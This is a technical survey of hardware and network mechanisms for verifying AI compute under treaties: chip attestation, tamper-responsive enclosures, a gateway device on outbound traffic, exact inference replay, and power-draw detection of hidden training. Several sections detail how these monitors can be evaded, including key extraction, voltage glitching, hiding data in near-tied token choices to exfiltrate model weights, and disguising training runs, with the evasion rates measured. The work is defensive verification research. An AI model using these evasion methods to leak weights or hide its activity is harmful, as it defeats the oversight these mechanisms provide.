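*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts attackers into three tiers:

| Attacker | Realistic methods | What the defence needs |
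|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding fees or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised jobs, flaws in licence checks | Features that high-end chips already have in some form |
| A well-funded non-state group, such as a smuggling network | Working out secrets from a chip's power use or radio emissions, disturbing its voltage to cause errors | Extra protective circuits or a hardened enclosure |
| A state | Opening chips to probe or rewire them, corrupting their design or production | Further research, and ways to detect tampering afterwards |

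A mechanism that is nearly ready for use against one attacker can be years away from resisting another. The taxonomy rates remote attestation as near-term if it only has to build on commercial security features, but as "requires R&D" if it has to resist a state with physical access. It gives location attestation the same split rating. Many on-chip mechanisms could therefore soon be good enough for domestic regulation but still unsuitable for a treaty between great powers. These ratings reflect one researcher's reading of published work, and classified programmes may be further along.

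### How a chip signs a record of its work

Chipmakers already sell most of the necessary parts, mainly for use in the cloud. Combined, the parts would produce a signed log:

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a secret key into each chip and records the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's signatures, but producing them takes the secret key.
2. When the chip starts, secure boot checks that its firmware carries the chipmaker's signature and refuses to load anything else. Rollback protection also rejects old versions, which may have known flaws.
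3. Confidential computing runs the job in a sealed area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which shields the code and data from the rest of the machine.
4. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with its secret key. This signed statement is the attestation.
5. A temporary key, which the secret key vouches for, signs hashes of any code and data that the job loads later.
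6. An auditor receives the files, confirms that they match the signed hashes, and checks whether the job followed the rules.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were building systems of this kind.

The scheme works only while the secret key stays inside the chip. An attacker who extracts the key can train a forbidden model on the chip while using the key on an ordinary computer to sign a log of a permitted job. The signatures would be valid, so the Verifier would have no reason to suspect the log.

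If every chip has its own key, stealing a key compromises only that chip's records. The chipmaker's firmware-signing key is a bigger risk, because a government that obtained it could make every chip of that type accept firmware that falsifies logs. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point out that hardware vendors manage the keys by default in today's systems. Under a treaty, the vendor may answer to one of the parties.

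Some attacks, such as voltage glitching, don't need a key. The attacker replaces the firmware and briefly disturbs the power supply just as secure boot checks the signature, which can make the check pass. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check and comparing the results. Researchers have also repeatedly used software attacks to break into SGX, Intel's earlier system of sealed areas.

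In 2025, academic researchers used physical attacks to extract attestation keys from fully updated server processors, with less than $1,000 of equipment. Manufacturers had not promised to prevent this, since the commercial threat models for AI chips exclude physical attacks, as Thiergart and colleagues note. They add that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a sealed area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor can undermine the AI chip too.

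Even an unforgeable log covers only the jobs the owner chose to run under this system. The owner can run other software on the same chip without logging it. The Verifier would still need either compute accounting to find the unlogged hours or hardware that blocks unlogged jobs.

### The FlexHEG design

Adding a separate security device to each AI chip would avoid relying on features that chipmakers designed for cloud customers. The best-developed proposal is the FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) wrote up for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Co-author David Dalrymple came up with the original concept.

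A FlexHEG has two main parts, a guarantee processor and an enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer between the AI chip and everything else, and it can access the data and instructions that go in and out. The enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor, and protects them from snooping and interference. If someone breaks in, the enclosure wipes the secrets, including the key that the device uses to sign its claims.

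To confirm that a training run stayed under a FLOP limit, the system would work roughly like this:

1. The owner declares which chips will work together.
2. Their guarantee processors look up one another's public keys and exchange temporary encryption keys.
3. Each device encrypts the data that leaves its enclosure, so only the declared chips can use it.
4. Each guarantee processor tracks the work of its own chip, and the processors combine their totals.
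5. The system signs a statement that the run used less than the agreed number of FLOP. The statement reveals neither the exact number nor anything about the model.

The encryption overhead is acceptable if the enclosure includes the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between H100s would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. If the memory were outside the enclosure, encrypting all traffic to it would take about 11 per cent.

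The guarantee processor's design would be open, so each side could check it for hidden surveillance functions or deliberate weaknesses. Publishing the design of an AI chip would give away trade secrets, but a guarantee processor can be much simpler and slower. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, enough to recheck the work of one of that chip's 192 processing units.

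Engineers could build the device into new AI chips or add it to existing ones. A guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip has the best access to data and is harder to bypass. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. The older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, or until 3.7 to 7.9 years after chipmakers start.

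A retrofit could be faster and would need less help from chipmakers. The most promising version replaces the network card, which already carries the traffic between servers and can read the AI chip's memory. But an attacker can more easily disconnect an added part or feed it false data. A retrofit also makes the supply chain harder to secure, because someone could divert chips before the device is installed.

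Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for this decade. That now looks very unlikely. One prototype measures power use, but in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had yet fabricated the full architecture or tested it against physical attacks.

### Enclosures that show tampering and enclosures that respond to it

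A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs if someone has opened it. It can be fairly simple, such as a seal backed by the video cameras that most data centres already have. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects and responds to a break-in as it happens. Fine conductors run through its walls, and circuits monitor their resistance or capacitance, which changes when a drill or probe cuts through. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off.

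The right response to tampering depends on what the treaty needs. Wiping the chip's signing key is enough to prevent false records, because the chip can no longer sign anything. But the chip still works, and a state that openly abandons the treaty won't care about leaving evidence. If the treaty needs a guarantee about future use, the enclosure has to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest a burst of voltage from charged capacitors, which engineers could add to existing chips, or thousands of tiny one-way switches built into new ones. A more experimental option is to ignite a thin layer of nanothermite on the chip's surface. With any of these methods, a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

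A method between the two uses a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny random variations in an object, in this case the enclosure wall. Breaking the wall changes the measurements and so destroys the key, without any battery. If the chip needs that key to decrypt its firmware, breaking in should also disable the chip. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a state would need to obtain the decrypted firmware only once to unlock all of its chips, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

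Banks and governments have used tamper-responsive devices for decades to protect cryptographic keys. The American standard for them is FIPS 140, and in 2025 only four devices on sale had its highest rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of those four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Gekker and colleagues caution that the scope of the current version, FIPS 140-3, does not explicitly include attacks by states. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but find it hard to estimate what each additional device would cost to break.

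Those devices also protect small, simple processors. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to get through the enclosure. Engineers could fit a barrier between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the barrier goes around the cooling system instead, it needs openings for air or liquid, and an attacker could reach through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal foam that blocks any straight path, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

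The size of the enclosure involves a similar compromise. An enclosure around a whole server rack is easier to design and works with many types of chip, but an attacker who opens it gets many chips at once, and its larger surface has more places for flaws. Repairs are also a problem because chips fail and an enclosure is safest if nobody ever opens it. The owner could install spare chips and leave the broken ones in place. That is simple in some networks, but it would cause trouble in Google's TPU clusters, where data passes from chip to chip across a grid.

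### Checking a chip against its published design

An enclosure protects a chip only after the chip is sealed inside. A state that compromises the design or the factory can put a weakness in every chip of a production run, and inspectors will still find the seals intact. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips.

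An open design helps only if both sides can confirm that the finished chip follows it. Trippel and Shin (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, explain why this is hard. Leading factories are so expensive that even states send their designs to someone else's, and a finished chip is too opaque to inspect comprehensively. Trippel and Shin therefore wrote software for use before manufacture. It counts the ways a factory could add a given attack to a completed layout, so that designers can remove those opportunities.

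*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists three approaches, which a Verifier could combine. The designer can lock the circuit so that it works only after receiving a key that the factory never has. Inspectors can image finished chips under a microscope and compare them with the design. The parties can also track each chip through production, using an identity based on its physical quirks.

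Locking protects an honest designer from a dishonest factory, so it does little for a Verifier who distrusts the designer. Imaging guards against both a dishonest designer and a dishonest factory, and inspectors could use it on randomly chosen chips. The comparison is one of the open problems on Baker and colleagues' list.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the available checks from design through manufacture and found that none gives enough protection alone. As Cankaya and colleagues summarise the survey, this conclusion concerns a high-capability adversary, and software updates can't repair the damage once the chips are in use. They mention three of the attacks, and each would get past a different check:

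- Designers often buy parts of a chip's design from other companies. If one of those parts contains a hidden flaw, the finished chip will match its published design perfectly.
- A factory can change the chemical doping of a few transistors, which alters how they behave but leaves the wiring as it was. A microscope image of the wiring would look correct.
- Someone can swap the piece of silicon inside the package after inspectors have checked the factory.

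Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. Neutral verification bodies could carry out the checks, using methods that let manufacturers share data without exposing their secrets. A small guarantee processor would be easier to check this way than an AI chip.

Petrie and Aarne offer two ways to reduce the reliance on imaging. One is to use a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure makes physical changes easier to spot, and the user can vary the configuration so that the factory can't predict where to put a hidden circuit. The other is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and use the majority result. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem with a network device that doesn't require both sides to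 trust the same processor.

### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

No current product is known to withstand tampering by a state that owns it. Gekker and colleagues cite an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that could. They were writing about a sealed module for storing and running model weights, but on-chip mechanisms pose the same difficulty of putting what is effectively a full AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. They think the complete module is probably several years from production.

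*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the same range for on-chip mechanisms and credits it to earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, so the two figures may be one estimate repeated. The taxonomy adds four years for the new chips to become widespread. If development had started in July 2026, deployment would finish between early 2032 and mid-2034. Governments can insist on such features because chipmaking is concentrated, but the taxonomy expects that concentration to erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones.

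Many researchers reply that a treaty doesn't need perfect tamper resistance. According to the taxonomy, tampering has to cost a company or smuggler more than compliance would, while tampering by a state only has to leave evidence that inspectors can find. Nuclear safeguards rely on the same principle, since a state can cut an IAEA seal but can't easily hide that it did.

The argument is strong when the state has to alter many chips. Suppose it owns 100,000 H100s and needs 3,200 of them for a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors who open 71 enclosures at random have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip, by the sampling formula. If they recognise expert tampering only one time in ten, they need about 720 inspections for the same chance of detecting one, which is still manageable.

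The argument is weaker on cost. The taxonomy describes probing or editing thousands of chips one by one as economically implausible, even for a highly capable state. But a budget of $1 billion, the figure in the SL5 standard, would allow more than $300,000 for each of 3,200 chips. Nobody has published what an attack on each chip would cost, so the claim that such attacks don't scale is still a guess. Paying skilled attackers to break prototypes would help settle it.

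Checking for evidence of tampering also doesn't protect against a weakness that was in the chip from the start, because the weakness leaves no sign on the enclosure. A Verifier who relies on seals also needs checks on design and manufacture, which are less developed.

### The risk of remote control

A mechanism that can disable chips to enforce a treaty can also disable them during a trade dispute or a war. One proposal, offline licensing, would cut a chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expired. A few countries, above all the United States, dominate chip production, so according to the taxonomy, importing countries are likely to reject any system that lets those producers disable imported chips. The IAEA, by comparison, has no power to shut down a nuclear plant remotely.

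Petrie and colleagues separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, and they let the parties decide who sets the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. Another part of their design weakens these protections. Guarantee processors could, for example, require a firmware update every three months and block the chip without one. Anyone who must approve the update could then disable a rival's chips by withholding approval.

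Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. How much this helps depends on what happens when they disagree. If chips keep running until every state agrees to stop them, a violator can block enforcement against itself. If chips stop unless every state agrees to renew their licences, any one state can shut down the others' chips. A majority vote avoids both outcomes, but a great power may not accept being outvoted about its own data centres. The taxonomy rates such shared control as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen when a party fails to respond.

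A treaty could instead use the hardware for verification only. Signed records and a tamper-evident enclosure would be enough for that, and Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as optional. But later firmware could add enforcement, since a guarantee processor that all data must pass through can block the data. A wary state might therefore insist on a device that can observe the chip but cannot interrupt it. The Verifier would then lose some security, because Petrie and Aarne put the processor in the data path to make its readings harder to fake.

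## Network taps and re-running declared work

Network taps are monitoring devices placed on the cables outside a chip. They avoid some of the difficulty of securing the chip itself, and engineers can add them to hardware already in use. Baker and colleagues therefore proposed them, and asked researchers to find a way to show that a cluster ran only the declared job, using the data that passes between its chips, including the programs sent to them. A solution would help confirm that declarations are true (their subgoal 1A) and that known data centres did no secret work (subgoal 2A).

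Most of the progress since then has been on an easier version of this problem. Cankaya and colleagues tap the links between the data centre and the outside world rather than those between chips. They reason that the results of a secret job are of little use until they leave the building. If the Prover can trace everything that leaves to a declared job, and the Verifier can re-run samples of those jobs, it is hard to get the results of a secret job out.

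### The Secure Gateway Device

The design is for a data centre that runs models for outside customers. Customers' requests arrive encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the site decrypts them. The Secure Gateway Device goes just behind this point, before the internal network that leads to the servers, so it handles readable traffic in both directions. A packet (a small unit of network traffic) on its way out goes through these steps:

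1. The two sides prepare random numbers in advance. Each side's machine picks a number and commits to it with a hash. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither side can steer the result.
2. A component called a warden overwrites the parts of the packet's header that the Prover could otherwise choose freely, such as port numbers, because those choices could carry a hidden message. It uses the shared random numbers, since predictable values would help hackers take over connections.
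3. The warden holds packets back and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message either.
4. A processor that the Verifier trusts hashes the contents of a group of packets.
5. The hash travels to the Verifier along its own optical fibre, through a re-timing device that the Prover controls.

The Verifier's processor reads the Prover's secrets in step 4. This is acceptable only because the processor can send data out only through the hash fibre, which the Prover can watch through an optical splitter. The splitter divides a beam of light between two fibres and has no electronics to corrupt. An isolator, which is also passive, keeps light from travelling backwards. The Prover uses its copy of the light to recompute each hash and confirm that nothing else has gone to the Verifier.

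The Prover's re-timer removes any signal hidden in the timing or shape of the light pulses. The Verifier doesn't trust the re-timer, so a second splitter after it sends a copy of its output back to the Verifier's processor, which checks that the hashes are unaltered. Both sides also check the warden's output to see that it used the agreed random numbers.

Each processor therefore has to be trusted by only one side, because the other side can check what the processor sends. The only parts both sides have to trust are the splitters and isolators, which are far easier to inspect than a processor. Neither side has to prove to its rival that a chip is free of sabotage, which would be difficult.

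### Storage, sampling and cost

A hash is useless without the matching data, so the Prover has to store everything the device hashes for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya's team estimate the storage needed for 100,000 Nvidia H100-generation chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They pessimistically assume that every token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting, and that every packet gets its own hash. In a year, the Verifier would collect about 200 petabytes of hashes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the Prover would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of traffic. Hard drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

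Hashing packets in groups would cut the number of hashes and keep the Verifier from working out what the packets contain. A hash hides its contents only if nobody can guess them. A packet with a single token has about 200,000 possible contents if the formatting around it is predictable, so the Verifier could hash them all and find the match. A group of a hundred packets has far too many possible contents to try.

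The 3,200 random challenges in the team's example would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing misreporting that affects one record in a thousand, but that may be too lenient a standard for model weights. A one-terabyte model, sent out once, would make up less than a millionth of the year's traffic in the estimate above, so the Verifier would need about 4 million challenges for the same chance of catching it. The computation would still be manageable. If each challenge meant re-running 1,000 tokens, the total would be 4 billion tokens, which the monitored cluster produces in 20 seconds.

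The device should also be cheap to develop. The team expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. The demonstration would need only the device, one server running an AI model, and a second server for checking.

### What the gateway leaves open

The gateway is still a specification. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Existing hardware makes this gap less worrying. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to timestamp trades. Nobody has yet put the parts together and paid skilled attackers to try to break the result.

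The device limits how much of a secret job's result can get out, but it doesn't stop the job or detect it. This works well when the result is a large file, such as a newly trained model, but poorly when it fits in a sentence. For example, someone could fake a hardware failure and encode a little information in when a response breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel could carry about a kilobit a day from a cluster of 200,000 chips, which is far too little to steal a model but enough for a short message. The design doesn't limit hidden messages going in, since customers can write whatever they like in their requests. To find the secret job itself, a Verifier would need some account of what the chips were used for.

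The approach also depends on the gateway being the only way out. The Prover owns the building and could try to send data by radio, along the power lines or through changes in heat. The team leave these channels to physical monitoring, which they don't design. They compare the problem to an insider threat, because the Verifier is trying to stop the Prover from communicating with its own hardware. Guarding a site with 100,000 chips may well be harder than building the gateway.

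### Why honest replays disagree

A hash shows only that the Prover has kept the data it sent. To check whether the declared model produced that data, the Verifier picks a hash. The Prover then retrieves the requests and responses that the hash covers and submits them to a secure facility, which a later section describes. The facility runs the declared model on the same requests and compares its outputs with the submitted responses.

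A verifier can check a declared response without generating it again. A model normally produces one token at a time, but it can read a finished text in a single pass and calculate which token it would have chosen at every position. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put this at 3 to 10 times the speed of generating the text.

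A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software then picks one partly at random. A starting number called a seed determines all the random choices, so anyone with the seed can repeat them. The comparison should therefore be exact in principle, but in practice the scores vary slightly between runs because, as with replayed training, the rounding depends on the order of the additions.

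*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a result. It uses three numbers in a 16-bit format common on AI chips: 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the chip starts with the last two, the exact sum is −65,503, which the format can't store. The chip rounds it to −65,504, and adding 65,504 gives 0.

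Different chips group their additions differently. Badash and colleagues gave two Nvidia chips the same sum of four products:

(65,504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001) + (−65,504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001)

The correct answer is 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0.

Such errors rarely change which token has the highest score, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. The changed token then affects everything the model writes after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different answers.

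If the Verifier accepts these differences as honest, the Prover can exploit them. Wherever two tokens are nearly tied, the Prover can deliberately choose between them, and over many responses these choices can encode a hidden message. The gateway would hash this text like any other. Tolerating differences in the arithmetic could also hide changes to the software, or extra requests that the chips process alongside the declared ones.

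### Measuring and limiting the slack

Karvonen and colleagues reduce the slack by having the Verifier use the Prover's seed. In the sampling method they study, the software adds a random number gᵢ to the score ℓᵢ of each token i, scaled by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the largest total:

ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

The Verifier computes the same totals and measures how far the total for the Prover's token falls below the highest total. If the Prover is honest, any mismatched tokens should have nearly equal totals, so a large gap is suspicious.

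The experiments used three open models of 8 to 30 billion weights, with about a million tokens for each configuration. Some simulated providers were honest but used different chips or software, while others cheated, for instance by running a compressed version of the model. More than 98 per cent of honest tokens matched exactly. The test identified a model compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Small changes were harder to detect when the Verifier had to allow for several kinds of chip. For the 30-billion-weight model, the basic test could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 only when the hardware matched.

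If the provider also records a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, two tokens are enough to detect the 4-bit model. But these fingerprints show only that the right model processed the text. A Prover could write any text, run the model over it and get valid fingerprints, so the Verifier still needs the test on tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues asked how much information an attacker could smuggle out despite such a test. Their attacker has taken over a company's servers and wants to steal its model weights, but a Prover sending out secret results would use the same channel. Their detector estimates how likely ordinary rounding noise is to have produced each token and flags the unlikely ones. For the 30-billion-weight model, it cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take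 more than 200 days instead of about one.

That protection shrinks as the data centre grows. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5 per cent into about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity produces 400 million tokens a second, so the hidden channel could carry 40 megabits per second and leak the same model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the Prover manipulates every response. But a treaty would be meant to cover clusters like this, so a 200-fold reduction isn't enough.

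The detector also raises too many false alarms. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that honest replays of four models differed in only 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens, but that 41 to 87 per cent of responses contained at least one difference. When they raised an alarm at the first token that Rinberg's method classed as dangerous, nearly every honest series of 250 responses set it off. A treaty that relied on this rule would not last long, because honest parties would regularly look guilty.

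Their alternative pools weak evidence over many responses. It works like a gambler who bets that the Prover is cheating, at odds that are fair or worse if the Prover is honest:

1. The Verifier measures how often honest responses contain a mismatch too wide to be a near-tie, and takes a cautious upper estimate, q.
2. The evidence starts at 1. After each response, the Verifier multiplies it by 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the bet.
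3. The Verifier raises an alarm if the evidence reaches 200.

If the Prover is honest, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. (The full method averages seven such bets, for mismatches of different widths.) Allowing for errors in estimating q, the total risk of a false alarm is 1 per cent.

The method caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seeds could restrict themselves to near-ties. Against these attackers, the method always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token from one model within 250 responses, but never detected a leak of 0.030 from another. At 0.030 bits per token, the 200,000-chip cluster could still send out a terabyte in about eight days.

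A Prover runs the software and would normally know the seeds, so the harder case is the relevant one for a treaty. These results probably understate what pooling can do, since a Verifier could study far more than 250 responses and use more than 125 to estimate the honest rate. But the method needs a trustworthy sample of honest traffic from the same model, chips and software, and a Prover has an incentive to make that sample look noisy.

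### Removing the slack

Eliminating the slack would be better than measuring it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness came from differences in how the runs were set up. Two runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different chips of the same type, when they used the same software versions, number format, division of work between chips, and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The only real randomness came from operations in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. These operations appeared only in some software for compressed models, and switching to another routine removed them.

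Most of these conditions stay fixed while a model is in service. Batch size changes constantly, but the Prover can log it as one whole number for each pass through the model. The Verifier can then demand an exact match.

The Verifier also does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and it matched every bit of a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights. Badash and colleagues independently reproduced large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's work, for three generations of Nvidia chips.

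Exact replay would also let the Verifier use rounding errors to detect undeclared work. If a Prover secretly put extra requests in a batch, the hardware would usually sum numbers in a different order and round them differently, so a replay at the declared batch size would not reproduce the same bits. The Verifier would need a record of the model's internal values to see the difference, because the output text is the same in most configurations.

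Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary because real providers mix chips and software and don't share one fixed setup. This argument is persuasive for a customer checking a cloud company. But a treaty can require the Prover to log its configuration, so exact replay looks like the better goal for treaty verification, with statistical tests for anything that doesn't match.

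Some obstacles remain. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) confirms that the final bits depend mainly on the order of additions, but notes that Nvidia doesn't fully disclose the order its standard library uses. Developers can avoid the problem with software that fixes the order regardless of batch size. An early version slowed models by about 20 per cent, though the Chinese company DeepSeek reports little slowdown from the software behind its V4 model. Frontier models are also far larger than the one Cankaya reproduced in full, and they run across many chips.

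Zero-knowledge proofs also require exact arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. That is far too slow for checking every response, but 30 machines running it could prove a sample of 3,200 passes in about a day. Cankaya has since written about underestimating how soon these proofs could be useful, and now also sees promise in less invasive ways of capturing evidence than network taps.

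### Traffic between chips

For inference, most of the remaining work is engineering: building the gateway, logging configurations and extending exact replay to the largest models. Sealing the building against other channels and solving the problem that Baker and colleagues originally set both still require some research.

One reason is the volume of data. In Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, each chip accounted for about one gigabyte of traffic per second during training. In the gateway estimate, 100,000 chips together send out 40 gigabytes per second, or about 1/2,500 as much per chip. Storing all the training traffic would be far more expensive, and delaying it to clean and re-time the packets would slow the run. Cankaya and colleagues describe taps on these internal links as an additional defence and leave the details to later work.

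The gateway alone would reveal little about a training run, because the run may send out almost nothing for months and then a single large file of weights. The file's hash identifies the model that was sent out but doesn't show how the Prover made it. To check that, the Verifier would have to replay parts of the training, which has the same difficulties as in Shavit's design, or find outside evidence of what the chips were doing during the run.

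## Detecting hidden training from power draw

Electricity use is one kind of outside evidence about what chips were doing during a run. Every operation takes energy, and a Verifier can measure the current with its own meter, a type of analog sensor, without seeing any code, data or weights. In workload classification, the Verifier uses the readings to try to tell training from inference or other work by its physical traces. In compute accounting, the Verifier uses them to check whether the declared jobs add up to all the chip time available at a site.

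CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made an early proposal of this type for military machines such as drones. After inspectors had approved a drone's software, a monitor would record the radiation its electronics gave off while running the software. An unexpected change in the radiation could mean someone had altered the code.

In the later lists, researchers doubted that such readings would be enough to monitor a state. Scher and Thiergart called classifying chips' work from power use "likely difficult", though more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could collect reliable examples. Baker and colleagues thought that even a correct classification would be too coarse for any of their four subgoals, because knowing that a chip is training doesn't reveal what it is training. In 2026, researchers began to measure how often disguised training escapes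 detection and how much overhead the disguise adds.

### Why training has a rhythm

A large training run repeats the same cycle. Each chip passes its share of the data forward through the model, then works backward to calculate how every weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The chips then exchange their results and wait for the slowest to finish before starting again.

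*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements of the cycle that chips repeat during training, which takes about a second. The chips compute for 55 to 80 per cent of that time, and their power draw drops by about 30 per cent while they exchange results. Because thousands of chips do this in step, the whole building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. The swings are large enough that grid operators already treat them as an engineering problem.

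Power draw during inference has no such regular cycle. The software adds and removes users' requests at every step, so the load keeps changing, and separate servers aren't synchronized. The power draw may fluctuate as much as in training, but the fluctuations are spread over many frequencies.

### Tests on individual chips

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) describes the first large adversarial test, which used the counters built into Nvidia chips. Once a second, the researchers recorded nine readings, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. A classifier made of 400 decision trees distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but it wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the other work as training. At that rate, a compliant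 site with 10,000 chips would have about 300 under suspicion at any moment, so a Verifier would have to combine many readings before acting.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade the classifier themselves, over five rounds and with 20 families of disguise. After each round they retrained the classifier, which then recognised every disguise in its training data. In the last round they could study the classifier itself, and up to 94 per cent of their disguised training escaped the version they had studied, which gives a Verifier good reason to keep its classifier secret. Retraining on some of these disguises raised detection of the others to between 43 and 87 per cent. Disguises that involved several chips were much less effective, with at least 99.6 per cent detected. This is encouraging for a treaty, because the runs it covers would need thousands of chips.

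The sensor is the weak point because the Prover controls the software that reports the counters and could fake the readings. The results hold only if the chip protects its counters from its owner, which again requires securing a chip against a state.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 in September by clamping a current probe around its power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models of 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power when the chip updates the weights, because memory speed limits that step and leaves the arithmetic units less busy.

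Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifiers detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule that checks for the dip raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 per cent. But they added the rule after seeing which disguise worked best, so it may work less well against a new one.

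### A simulated meter for a whole data centre

Fitting a probe to every chip could mean making and installing millions of probes. A meter on the building's supply would be much simpler, but it takes perhaps ten readings a second and measures only the combined power draw of all the jobs. In October, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether such a meter could still detect the rhythm of training. They had no data from a real facility, so they simulated one in which a single large job used 90 per cent of the power and several small training jobs ran in the background.

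The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links clog, which defeats a search for one fixed frequency. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a wandering tone:

1. Cut a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, and measure the strength of each frequency in each piece.
2. Give each frequency a score, which is the logarithm of its strength relative to the typical strength in that piece.
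3. Find the path through the pieces, one frequency in each, that has the highest total score after subtracting one point for every step up or down in frequency.
4. Divide the total by the number of pieces, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold that declared inference passes only 1 per cent of the time.

This tracker detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, however much the rhythm drifted. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98 per cent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 per cent when it drifted by 0.4 cycles a second. The equipment can be modest, because the meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

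The simulated adversary controls everything behind the meter and knows exactly how the tracker works, but can't touch the meter. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises at 46 settings in all, and in 43 of these the tracker still flagged at least 95 per cent of the five-minute recordings. One type of disguise did far better, in two versions:

| | Recordings hidden | Extra compute to reach the same quality | Runs caught within a day |
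|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 55% | 267% | 100% |
| Second version | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The figures for extra compute come from training a language model with 30 million weights. Careful tuning reduced the 93 per cent figure to 81 per cent.

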